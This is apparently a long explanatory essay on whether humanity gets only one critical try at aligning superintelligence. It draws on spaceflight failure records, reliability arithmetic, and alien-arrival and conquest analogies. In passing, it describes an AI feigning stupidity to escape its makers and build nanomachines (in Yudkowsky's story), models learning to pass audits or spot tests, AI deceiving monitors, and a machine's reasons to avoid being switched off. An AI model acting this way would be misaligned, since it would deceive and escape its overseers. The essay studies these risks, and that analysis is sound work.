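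Yudkowsky argues that little would transfer because the change from weak AI to a superintelligence that could kill everyone would be far larger than the change from a NASA test chamber to space, and NASA understood space much better than anyone understands the inside of an AI. He finds the opposite view too silly to state openly. But a large difference is not necessarily relevant to whether lessons transfer. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, whose older criticism of Yudkowsky had come up in the discussion, wrote that the essay did not change his mind. He thinks three kinds of work with weaker AIs can substantially lower the chance of catastrophe: alignment research, making society harder to attack, and getting useful work out of the AIs themselves. How much they lower it would depend on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger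 ones.

One reader in the same debate observed that if physicists fear a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, starting with a bomb a tenth of the size and working upwards doesn't help, because a safe explosion is no evidence that a larger one will be safe. Before the first nuclear test, physicists dealt with that fear by calculation, which they could do because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's motives change as it becomes more capable.

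The other comparison was with an asteroid heading for Earth. Failing to stop it would be final, but with enough warning, people could practise on harmless asteroids first, and the practice would carry over well because asteroids move in similar ways. The reader who first brought up asteroids had asked whether "one-shot" means anything more than "irreversible", since every extinction is irreversible. It does if it includes the claim that practice will not carry over, but anyone who uses the term that way is assuming the point in dispute.

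Kokotajlo proposed treating "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. Sending new astronauts to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip is barely a first try compared with reaching orbit when nobody has ever reached space. On this view, realistic tests that an AI cannot recognise as tests would make the eventual try less of a first, and monitoring and layers of backup would make failure less damaging.

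### Whether the first critical try could succeed

Several writers think it could. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a two-step route. Developers would first build AI agents about as capable as the most competent humans and as trustworthy as the most trustworthy ones. They would then direct those agents to solve the remaining problems of aligning much more powerful systems, so people would never have to align a superintelligence themselves.

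Yudkowsky partly accepts this. In a comment under his essay, he said it would count as a victory if a large group of AI "geniuses" could stabilise the world and could tell when they did not know how to align their successors. He doubts that geniuses by human standards would be good enough. The plan would also still involve a critical try, though an earlier one, because people would at some stage have to hand over the work to systems that could betray them. But that try may be easier with AIs of roughly human ability than with a superintelligence, and the tests before it would resemble it more closely.

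*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* gives 12 reasons for optimism. The most persuasive is that a first critical try is different from a first attempt at a safety method. Engineers don't build the same bridge 100 times to find out whether it will stand, because good blueprints are enough. A reader replied with Yudkowsky's point that developers grow AI rather than design it, so no blueprints exist. A weaker reason is that AlphaGo, a program that learned to beat the best human players at Go, never started playing chess. But a program that can only choose Go moves is easy to confine, whereas people want AGI because it can do almost anything.

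Some people at AI companies think the image of a single leap is out of date. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, progress has come in many small steps, and the expectation that alignment must work the first time has weakened. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, says in the article that safeguards can develop alongside the models. A 2025 plan on Anthropic's research blog depends on repeated attempts. Researchers would audit a model several times during training, and if they found signs of misalignment they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They would stop when the model appeared well aligned, or change plans if they kept failing in the same way.

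Small steps make premise 3 less convincing, because each new model differs less from the last. But the plan gives researchers many tries only while the model is too weak to resist, or while their audits can catch it. Repeating the process until the audits find nothing also risks producing a model that is good at passing audits.

Even an easy problem might defeat people who have to solve it in a hurry and on the first try. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has compared the easiest case, in which developers only need to train away faults they can readily detect, to building a steam engine, and he expects them to manage it. Another writer who took up the comparison was less confident. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but pumps do not need brakes, so nobody building steam engines had needed to think about brakes when Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered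 vehicle in 1769. His vehicle had none, and he is said to have crashed it into a wall. Later builders solved this simple problem, but an inventor who would die at the first mistake could easily have missed it.

Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. He would put the chance of success at about two in three if the only difficulties were having a single try and people's usual optimism about their own projects. Two independent tries at those odds would both succeed 44 percent of the time.

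How the risk changes from one try to the next matters even more. If it fell from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving every try up to and including the one with a 1/100 risk would be 1/100. If it fell faster, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving would stay above 1/2 however many tries there were. Kokotajlo thinks the critical tries will eventually end, because some generation of AI will find a reliable way to align its successors. An aligned AI would also help with the next try, so the tries would not be independent.

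His own estimate is much worse than 44 percent because he also considers companies' secrecy, their poor understanding of their systems and the pressure to beat their rivals. He puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 percent if companies carry on with their present plans. He reports that in several of his group's war games, AIs told their companies' chief executives that they could not reliably align the next model and needed more time, and the executives overruled them for fear of falling behind. The executives were played by participants. Real ones might behave better with lives at stake, but they would also face real competitors.

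## How often complex projects fail at the first attempt

The claim that new undertakings rarely work the first time is the easiest of the one-try argument's five premises to check, because people have kept records of their attempts. The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure or a first attempt.

### Late, broken or lost for good

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has assembled a database of more than 16,000 of them, from dams and railways to computer systems and Olympic Games. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner reported that only 8.5 percent came in on time and on budget, and only 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. The other 99.5 percent includes projects that work, such as a railway that opens two years late but still carries passengers, so a speaker who said that 99.5 percent of big projects fail would be misstating the result.

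A complex project can fail by being late, by not working, or by being destroyed beyond repair. Only the last kind of failure matches the claim about AI, and only loosely, because a company that loses a rocket can usually build another.

People easily confuse making a mistake with failing. *What are the flaws in this AGI argument?*, a short argument posted online for criticism, starts from the premise that humans have never completed a large engineering task without at least one mistake. It then assumes that a single mistake in aligning an AGI would leave it unaligned. One reader replied that deep learning systems are notorious for working despite mistakes. Another thought the first premise was too vague to test. People made mistakes while learning to launch satellites, but most launches of a particular satellite had none.

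### New rockets

Rocket launches make a better test than railways, because a rocket that doesn't reach orbit has clearly failed. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* lists the first flights of new rockets since 2010. An article in The Space Review, written to correct the belief that most new rockets fail, covers the first orbital attempt of each rocket family back to Sputnik. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* covers only brand-new designs, excluding those derived from older rockets. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, included only developers with at least five successful launches. For comparison, Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* covers every orbital launch in a single year, most of them by established rockets.

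| Source | Flights counted | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slingshot | First flights of new rockets since 2010 | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| The Space Review | First orbital attempt of each rocket family, up to 2006 | 21 of 48, plus 2 partial successes | 44% |
| Seradata | First flights of brand-new rockets since 2000 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Cross and Vesely | First and second flights of new or modified rockets by experienced developers, 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 | 10% |
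| Slingshot | All orbital launch attempts in 2024 | 8 of 259 | 3% |

Slightly more than half of new rocket types work the first time, so the slogan is not quite true even of rockets. Much of the variation probably comes from who built the rocket and how new it was. On Slingshot's list, all five new Chinese Long March rockets succeeded on their first flights, while those of start-ups such as Astra and Firefly failed. Japan's H3 also failed, despite its builders' experience. Cross and Vesely's figure is low partly because they count an old rocket with a new engine as new. In 2006, a contributor to The Space Review similarly argued that it was unfair to compare a start-up's rocket built from scratch with one derived from an earlier vehicle.

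The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. According to European Spaceflight, the head of the European Space Agency said before the first flight of Europe's Ariane 6 in 2024 that a heavy rocket's first flight had a 47 percent chance of a major anomaly. Ariane 6 reached orbit and released satellites, but its upper stage could not restart for a final burn, and Slingshot counts the flight as a failure.

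Rockets improve quickly after the first flight. In Slingshot's data, 27 percent of second flights failed and 6 percent of third flights, although these figures leave out rockets whose makers gave up. Cross and Vesely estimated that a fairly complex new rocket would have about a 1 in 7 chance of failing on its first flight, and about 1 in 75 after ten successful flights. They also warned that engineers' risk models usually describe a mature rocket, so they miss many of the design and installation errors that cause early failures. But they thought a testing programme that found and corrected every hidden defect beforehand could be worth as much as those ten flights.

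### First missions to Mars and the Moon

Space programs' first missions to Mars are a much smaller sample, with three failures out of seven. The Soviet Union's first probes, in 1960, never reached Earth orbit. The first American probe failed in 1964 when its protective cover did not come off, and Japan's first, launched in 1998, never entered orbit around Mars. The European Space Agency succeeded with its first orbiter in 2003, India in 2014, and the United Arab Emirates and China in 2021. The three failures were the three earliest missions, and later entrants could learn from other countries' probes.

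Stricter definitions would raise the number of failures to five. Europe's orbiter carried a British lander, Beagle 2, which never made contact from the surface. In 2011, China sent a small probe as a passenger on a Russian spacecraft that never left Earth orbit. Moon landings have had similarly mixed results. China's first lander worked in 2013, while India's first crashed in 2019 and its second succeeded in 2023.

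### Viking 1: an error in the repair mechanism

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses two lost spacecraft to show how hard it is to work on something nobody can reach. The first is Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in July 1976. Its main mission ended that November, according to NASA, but the lander was still sending weather reports six years later.

By then the Viking lander was wearing out. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, describes how contact ended. One of the lander's two radio receivers had failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna, which a stored program kept pointed at Earth. Three of the four batteries were also losing capacity, so in August 1982 a group of experts recommended discharging them to a set voltage instead of for a set time.

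By Mudgway's account, a station in Australia sent the lander new instructions for its batteries on 19 November, though NASA's history gives 11 November as the lander's last day. The expected reply never came. Engineers at first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch, but within about a week they realised that the new instructions had overwritten the data for pointing the antenna. They could not fix this by sending a correction, because the lander needed the antenna to receive it.

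The engineers used an old simulation to work out where the antenna might be pointing, and sent commands at high power, hoping some would reach it from the side. Three of these transmissions were useless because the engineers had left out a required sequence. A backup program would make the lander transmit on its own after about eight weeks without hearing from Earth, but that signal would have gone out through the same antenna, and none arrived. In April 1983 the engineers concluded that they probably could not restore contact, according to *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission for NASA. Investigators had considered other faults, so the antenna may not have been the only problem.

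Yudkowsky argues that even though the lander could receive software updates, nobody could walk over and fix it as a mechanic would fix a car. He compares the situation to an aeroplane, which still has weight even though its wings hold it up. Plans to correct a powerful AI after its release have the same weakness if an error, or the AI itself, can disable the means of correction.

The Viking 1 example illustrates well why a failure might be impossible to correct, but it is poor evidence that first attempts fail. Viking 1 was the first American attempt to land on Mars, and it worked for years longer than its main mission required.

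### Mars Observer: an old design on a new journey

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Before entering orbit, the spacecraft had to pressurise its fuel tanks, which involved firing small explosive valves. It turned off its transmitter, as planned, to protect the transmitter from the shock. Controllers expected to regain contact after 14 minutes but never did.

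With no wreckage and no data from those minutes, the investigators had to work by elimination. According to NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993), they assessed 59 possible failures and settled on the following sequence as the most probable:

1. During the long flight, a little of the oxidiser, the chemical that lets fuel burn in space, seeped backwards through two valves and condensed in cold tubing.
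2. When the explosive valves opened, high-pressure helium pushed this oxidiser into the fuel line, where the two chemicals ignited on contact.
3. The tubing burst, and escaping helium and fuel set the spacecraft spinning.
4. The spin triggered an emergency mode that cancelled the stored commands, including the one to turn the transmitter back on, as Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* explains.

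The evidence for this sequence is suggestive. Laboratory tests indicated that one or two grams of oxidiser could have leaked even through working valves, and the board calculated that a few tenths of a gram in the fuel line would be a serious concern. But most experiments that mixed oxidiser and fuel produced no surge in pressure. JPL's own reviewers reached the same general conclusions as the board, according to its *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*. Yudkowsky says the explosion happened when the engine restarted, but the board placed it during pressurisation, almost three days before the engine was due to fire.

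Yudkowsky emphasises that NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and had tested this one on the ground, but still lost it because this mission differed from the earlier ones. He argues that no test on Earth could have exactly reproduced 11 months of leakage in zero gravity. He also thinks AI companies take the danger far less seriously than NASA did.

That is true, but the tests after the loss revealed the leak in about 300 hours on the ground. Engineers could have run such a test before launch if somebody had asked for it. They had based the spacecraft on Earth-orbiting satellites, and the board criticised NASA for relying too much on that experience, although it found no direct link to the loss. Managers had also decided to postpone pressurising the tanks until the spacecraft neared Mars. Glenn Cunningham, the project manager, conceded in the Los Angeles Times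 (1994) that they had probably not analysed the new condition enough. Mars Observer therefore shows how easily people miss the one test that matters, which is worrying for AI, but not that such a test is impossible.

### Landing people on the Moon

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, on the first attempt to put people there. Earlier missions had already tested much of the journey. Robotic landers had shown that the surface could support a spacecraft, Apollo 8 had carried a crew around the Moon, and Apollo 9 had tested the landing craft in Earth orbit. In May 1969 Apollo 10 flew the craft to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. Apollo 11 had to add the final descent, the landing and the launch from the surface, and engineers understood the physics of all three.

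Even so, the landing nearly went wrong. A radar that the crew did not need for the descent overloaded the computer and set off alarms the astronauts did not recognise. The computer's designers had planned for overload, so it dropped its less important tasks and kept running. Controllers in Houston quickly told the crew to continue. In a rehearsal about two weeks earlier, they had needlessly called off a simulated landing because of a similar alarm, and had then listed the alarms that were safe to ignore. Armstrong saw that the computer was steering towards a field of boulders, took control and landed beyond it with less than a minute of fuel left.

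The crew could have abandoned the landing at any point during the descent. Once they had landed, they depended on a single engine to get them off the Moon. Its designers left out pumps and an igniter so that less could go wrong.

Before the Apollo programme succeeded, three of its astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967, and NASA redesigned the capsule. The programme got another try after a fatal mistake, but according to the one-try argument, humanity would not get another try with AI.

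### Unfolding the James Webb telescope

NASA could not rehearse the James Webb Space Telescope's most difficult manoeuvre in space. The telescope was too big for its rocket, so it travelled folded up and opened out on its way to a point about a million miles from Earth, where no astronaut could repair it. News reports often said that it had 344 single points of failure, meaning parts or steps with no backup. Kalia, Evans and colleagues (2022) confirm the number in *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* and write that the loss of any one would probably have meant losing the telescope. NASA's Thomas Zurbuchen, quoted in Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021), put the number of separate movements much lower, at about 50, and said that a Mars landing had only a third as many single points of failure as the telescope.

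Engineers usually deal with this problem by adding backups, and the mirrors had some. The sunshield, five thin layers each about the size of a tennis court, had no room for backups. 107 pins held the folded layers in place, and all of them had to release for the sunshield to open.

No facility was large enough to test the whole telescope in the conditions it would meet in space, according to Northrop Grumman's *One Shot to Do the Impossible*. NASA and its main contractor, Northrop Grumman, tested it in pieces and found many faults. Workers had damaged valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent. Dozens of screws came loose from the sunshield when engineers shook it. A 2018 review found that human errors had added $600 million to the project's cost and delayed it by 18 months. In late 2019 one of the devices that release the folded parts failed in a test, and its supplier redesigned it.

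NASA began tightening its checks on the James Webb Space Telescope in early 2019, using methods from human spaceflight that drew on lessons from the two space shuttle disasters. After the telescope reached the launch site, specialists inspected about 600 points on it. It launched on 25 December 2021, and by 12 January 2022 every mechanism had worked. Kalia and colleagues give the new checks much of the credit, but they helped design those checks, and one success is not enough to tell how much difference the checks made.

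According to *The James Webb telescope had 344 'single point failures' before launch* (Shapiro, 2022), some 20,000 people had worked on the telescope over almost two decades. It failed by Flyvbjerg's standard because it was late and far over budget. But the delays gave engineers time to find the faults that would have destroyed it, which helped to prevent the kind of failure that matters for AI.

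### The reliability arithmetic

Suppose a project has 200 steps, all of which must work, and each works 99.5 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole project works is 0.995 to the 200th power, or about 37 percent. If each step works 99.95 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 90 percent. For a project with 344 steps to have a 90 percent chance, each step must work about 99.97 percent of the time.

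Webb provides real figures for part of this calculation. Kalia and colleagues estimated, on cautious assumptions, that each of its 178 release devices would work between 99.94 and 99.96 percent of the time. If the devices were independent, the chance that at least one would fail was between 7 and 10 percent, even after years of testing.

The same calculation applies to risks that continue over time. *What are the flaws in this AGI argument?* calculates that, for people to have a 50 percent chance of surviving ten years alongside a superintelligence, it would need at least a 99.981 percent chance of avoiding disaster each day.

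But failures are rarely independent. If every release device came from one faulty batch, for example, many might stick at the same time. When a project needs every step to work, this clustering raises its chance of success, as long as each step is as reliable as before. In the extreme case where the 200 steps in the first example all work or all fail, the project succeeds 99.5 percent of the time instead of 37 percent.

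A backup helps less when the same cause can defeat both it and the main safeguard. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will both fail once in 10,000 times if they are independent, but as often as once in 100 if they share a cause of failure. Mars Observer had two valves in a row so that one could compensate for a fault in the other, but the oxidiser probably seeped through both. Viking's backup program depended on the antenna that had already failed.

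This arithmetic shows why a long chain of quite reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole, but nobody can use it to estimate the chance that AI will go wrong. There is no agreed list of the steps needed to align a superintelligence, and no record of how often each step works. The safeguards might also share a weakness, since an AI that could deceive one monitoring system might deceive others built the same way. Tests would not supply reliable figures either if the AI could tell that it was being tested.

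### Which reference class AI belongs to

Without such a sum, people fall back on comparing AI with past projects, and the table of rockets shows how much the estimate depends on which project they choose. If a superintelligence is like a newcomer's first rocket, a reasonable starting guess for the chance of failure might be about 45 percent. If it is more like an experienced company's modified rocket, the guess falls to about 10 percent. AI companies have trained many models, each building on the last, but none has trained a model that could defeat humanity. The choice between the two figures therefore depends on how much experience with weaker systems carries over, which the two sides already disagree about.

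Another writer in The Space Review objected to judging modern rockets by those of the early Space Age, when almost nobody knew how to build one. Someone who thinks AI safety is at a similarly early stage might reasonably prefer to compare it with those early rockets.

An optimist could instead compare AI with technologies that some people feared would end the world, such as the first nuclear bomb and large particle colliders. None of them did, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a failure.

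Yudkowsky thinks even the rocket figures are too optimistic a guide to AI, because good engineers succeed partly by refusing projects they don't understand well enough. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to make a contagious virus that safely stops people ageing. The engineer would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. A space probe, by contrast, starts from a design that should work according to known science. He thinks aligning a superintelligence is more like making the virus, and that people understand ageing much better than they understand what goes on inside a language model.

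The first atomic bombs support his emphasis on understanding. Physicists were so confident in the uranium design that the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima without first testing a complete one. They were less sure of the plutonium design, so they tested it before using it. Both designs worked at the first attempt, although nothing like them had existed before, so how well people understand a project can matter more than how new it is.

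Yudkowsky prefers the comparison with medieval alchemy, where the success rate was zero. But alchemy was certain to fail because no chemical recipe can turn lead into gold, and nobody has shown that aligning a superintelligence is impossible in the same way. His argument that developers lack a theory of their systems is stronger than this comparison.

The warning does not depend on the slogan being true, however. Even the 10 percent failure rate of experienced rocket builders would be an intolerable risk if a failure killed everyone. The rocket record does not show how likely an alignment failure is to be that bad.

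## The comparison with an alien arrival

A rocket has no plans of its own, while the alien comparison adds a second mind to the warning. People have used it to make at least four claims:

- People have notice of an arrival and are not preparing for it.
- The newcomers are far more capable than people.
- The newcomers' minds are unlike human minds.
- A weaker society fares badly when it meets a stronger one.

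A listener can accept some parts of the comparison and reject others. The aliens might be far more capable than people but mean no harm, or have very strange minds but little power.

### Notice without preparation

Both early versions of the alien message make this claim. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (May 2014), Hawking and his three co-authors imagined humanity telling the aliens to call when they arrive and adding, "we'll leave the lights on". They complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the risks of AI.

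Russell's email of 2019, the one that gets an out-of-office reply, gives 30 to 50 years' notice, according to Time.

Neither version gives the aliens a motive. The 2014 article called AI potentially the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and people would want to be ready for either. The email is therefore a good argument for preparing, but it gives no reason to think the aliens are hostile. Audiences may still assume they are, because they have seen films that begin this way.

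Russell has also made the argument with an asteroid instead of aliens. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he argued that people who detected an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069 wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. He was answering Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had compared fears about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

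How long preparation takes matters as much as when the aliens arrive. In a hypothetical case where the aliens will come in 30 to 50 years and preparing takes 20, people can safely wait another ten. If preparing might take 40 years, people may already be ten years late for the earliest arrival.

The aliens who send the email presumably know when they will arrive, but people have only forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive, and those forecasts differ by decades. The story also omits the obvious precaution of not building a superintelligence, because aliens who are already on their way will come whatever we do.

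Other versions restore that choice. Russell has called the project "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever, which also makes lasting obedience sound unlikely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, told ABC News that building superintelligence could fairly be compared to summoning an alien species, according to Life.ru's *Довольно страшно*. The following month Krattenmaker (2026), in *The alien invasion of our own making*, complained that we had created the aliens ourselves and were letting them take over without a fight. In these versions the aliens' arrival depends on human decisions, so the comparison supports stopping as well as preparing.

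The out-of-office joke is also dated. After more than 30,000 people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training giant AI systems, Russell told Time that "humanity returned to the office". AI companies and governments now employ people to work on the problem, but they may not finish in time. Russell thought it increasingly likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before a way to make it safe.

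### How far ahead the newcomers are

On 22 May 2008, Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a short story in which humans take the place of the AI and slow-witted aliens take the place of its makers.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern, one every second. After about six weeks they stop, having delivered some 4.2 million bits. Ten years later a second batch arrives, then a third. The scientists work out that each batch is one frame of a film shot in a universe with five dimensions of space. By the fifth frame, they can predict nearly everything they see.

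Thousands of years later, the humans realise that creatures with tentacles are trying to teach them the word "rock". They also conclude that the creatures aren't very bright and that the Earth is a simulation running on the creatures' computer. Humanity pretends to be stupid, and the aliens never suspect anything. It persuades them to connect it to their internet, then tricks one of them into mixing the contents of some vials that came in the post, which produces tiny machines under human control. All this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens.

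Yudkowsky wrote the story to show how much a mind could learn from very little evidence. On average, one bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 well-chosen bits could in principle single out one possibility in a million. He argued that human scientists come nowhere near this limit. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

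The limit is real, but we can learn little from it about what any actual mind could do. Three frames of an apple fit Newton's simpler theory just as well as Einstein's, and even a very clever mind can't find a difference that the camera did not record. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit unrelated to a question gives no information about it.

An animated version in 2024 restarted the argument. One viewer enjoyed the story but thought it a very bad analogy for AI, because the humans in it have a whole universe in which to think and run experiments, while an AI has only the computers that people give it. The viewer also found it absurd that the humans could work out how five-dimensional creatures reproduce by watching them handle a rock. The viewer's last objection was that the first dangerous AI would come after many weaker ones, whose misbehaviour would have alerted people.

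Another viewer agreed that the analogy was poor but thought the story still supported a narrower point: an AI that was vastly superior and had the wrong aims would be a grave danger unless people took other serious precautions. That seems right, but the superiority is a premise of the story. Fitting half a billion years into three days means thinking about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, whereas today's language models write perhaps tens of times as fast as a person types.

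The newcomers may not need a lead that large. In *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, an Aventine podcast interview, Russell points out that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than humans, even for strings of digits, and that this has not helped them control us. He thinks a machine might still be worse than people at some things, and that the important question is whether human intelligence is enough to control it.

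Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, prefers to compare the gap to that between adults and three-year-olds. He told the radio station LBC that an adult could easily get small children to hand over power by promising them free candy for a week, as Heren reported. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said in a July 2025 talk that he expects a gap because copies of an AI system can instantly share what they learn, which people cannot do.

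Adults hold nearly all the power over three-year-olds, and most three-year-olds do well because their parents love them. Hinton has drawn this lesson from the toddler comparison himself, proposing that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct.

### Minds unlike ours

In May 2023, as he was leaving Google, Hinton said it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite noticed "because they speak very good English", according to The Spectator's *We may be history* (2023). In this version of the analogy, the aliens are already here, and their fluency hides how foreign they are.

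Hinton still uses the comparison. In a lecture at MIT on 26 May 2026 called "Are We Creating Alien Beings?", he discussed how people might live alongside superintelligent AI (MIT IMES, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2026). But the headline of Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* quotes him as calling AIs "Beings Like Us".

The two statements are more compatible than they seem. In *Living with Alien Beings*, the summary of another talk, Hinton rejects the idea that AI systems cannot have experiences, emotions or genuine desires. The important word for him seems to be "beings". He wants people to accept that something with desires of its own has arrived, and he can believe this and still think its mind works rather like ours. Many listeners will take "alien" to mean incomprehensible, which is a different claim.

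He also thinks people can influence what the beings are like, whereas nobody has that kind of influence over real aliens. In Fortune (2026) he says that anyone who cared about humanity's future might try many different approaches in the hope of developing better beings, and that companies in a hurry to get rich will just build a huge computer.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is more interested in AI's strangeness than in the idea of an arrival. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, he suggested that "AI" might be better understood as short for "alien intelligence", because AI systems increasingly make decisions and create things in ways that do not depend on human designs. He does not mean that anything comes from space or that anyone has sent a warning.

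Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opened his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says the one question she would ask the aliens is how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. The aliens here are an older civilisation that might have good advice about the danger of AI, so the scene doesn't compare AI to aliens. Later in the essay, however, Amodei asks readers to imagine, as a national security adviser would, 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. This is an arrival story with humans in place of aliens, and it doesn't depend on the newcomers thinking strangely.

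Hinton's joke about good English does support the modest conclusion that fluency is poor evidence of a human mind. Freire and colleagues call the mistake of inferring a human mind from fluent language "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. People are used to coherent, responsive language coming only from other people, so they tend to perceive a person behind a chatbot even when they know it is a program. But the absence of a human mind does not show that there is an alien one. There might be a strange mind behind the words, a partly familiar one, or nothing that deserves to be called a mind.

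### What happens to the weaker party

Hawking also warned about real aliens, saying in 2010 that most life elsewhere was probably simple but that contact with an intelligent species could be devastating (Centauri Dreams, 2010). Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, discussed this alongside Hawking's 2014 statement that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He noted that the two warnings, if taken seriously, could imply that we should neither look for advanced civilisations nor try to build superior machines.

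Hawking cited human history as evidence: "We only have to look at ourselves". The usual examples are the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. In a 2020 essay on these conquests, Kokotajlo argued that a small group with modest advantages in technology and experience can take over a large region, so an AI might not need godlike powers to do the same.

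But the conquerors had a great deal of help. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war, and tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other rival states fought on Cortés's side. Pizarro reached the Inca Empire just after a civil war. The epidemics have no obvious counterpart in AI, except perhaps an engineered epidemic, but the alliances do. Cortés could use the Tlaxcalans because they hated the Aztecs more than they feared him, and rival companies or governments might likewise hand power to an AI system to beat one another.

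Other societies held off European powers. Japan expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and kept European traders under tight control for two centuries. The Mapuche held most of southern Chile against the Spanish for even longer. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. History shows that contact with a stronger society is dangerous, but without a complete list of contacts, nobody can calculate how often the weaker side loses. Both sides were also human and about equally intelligent, so the conquests may understate the danger from AI if that danger comes from superior intelligence. They may also overstate it, because the conquerors arrived already wanting gold, land and converts.

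Writers on extraterrestrial contact disagree about whether aliens would have such wants. Centauri Dreams' *Musings on Solitude and Contact* (2012) suggests that competitive evolution could have made other species expert at conquest, as it did ours, so nobody should assume good intentions. In 2011, Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman published a long list of scenarios, including plausible ones in which contact would help humanity, harm it or make no difference. Some of the harm was unintended. Visitors might, for instance, bring a disease by accident.

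AI did not evolve by competing for food and territory, which removes one reason to expect it to behave like a conquistador. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has argued that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds one in. Russell replies that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because being switched off would stop it from achieving that objective. If he is right, AI could come into conflict with people without hating them or wanting to conquer them. His argument is about how goals work, however, and the conquest of the Aztecs gives it no further support.

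Even kind visitors could do damage. The same 2012 article asks whether people would still bother to make their own discoveries if an older civilisation sent us an encyclopedia of everything it knew. This may be the alien-contact literature's most useful idea for thinking about AI, because a helpful and obedient AI could also discourage people from making discoveries.

### The case that AI is nothing like an arrival

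Unlike aliens, AI systems are built by people, who train them largely on human writing, choose which ones to keep, and release them one after another. Barnett, who objects to most analogies for AI, considers the alien one among the worst.

Barnett expects people to deliberately shape AI systems to do jobs that humans now do, so the systems will be "born directly into our society". They will speak our languages, share many of our concepts, work alongside people everywhere and be friends to hundreds of millions. Customers will want systems they can trust, so developers will inspect their models and select the well-behaved ones. Progress will probably come in small steps, and regulation will increase as the effects grow. Barnett added that plenty could still go wrong.

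The gradual progress he describes makes AI's arrival less like a single landing and gives people chances to learn from weaker systems, although how much they would learn is disputed. Human training data makes it less likely that the mind will be wholly foreign. Selection by developers is a good reason to doubt the parallel with conquest, since the Aztecs could not choose what kind of Spaniards arrived. None of these differences makes AI less capable or shows that people are preparing well enough.

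Barnett expects engineering to determine directly how AI systems behave, but developers reward behaviour and hope that the right motives come with it. One reader pointed out that his forecast also depends on future AI being much like today's language models. A system that learned mainly by trial and error, and hardly at all from human writing, might share far fewer of our concepts. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, has compared the problem to predicting how an octopus will think before octopuses exist, with only their sea-snail ancestors to study.

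### How human-like language models are inside

Researchers can investigate part of this dispute by looking inside today's models. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a simplified copy of the model whose parts were easier to interpret, traced which parts influenced an answer, and tested their explanations by switching parts off or on in the original.

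Some of what they found looks familiar. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, much of the same internal machinery was active in all three languages, which suggests that the model has concepts not tied to any one language. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, it came up with possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it ended the line with "habit" instead.

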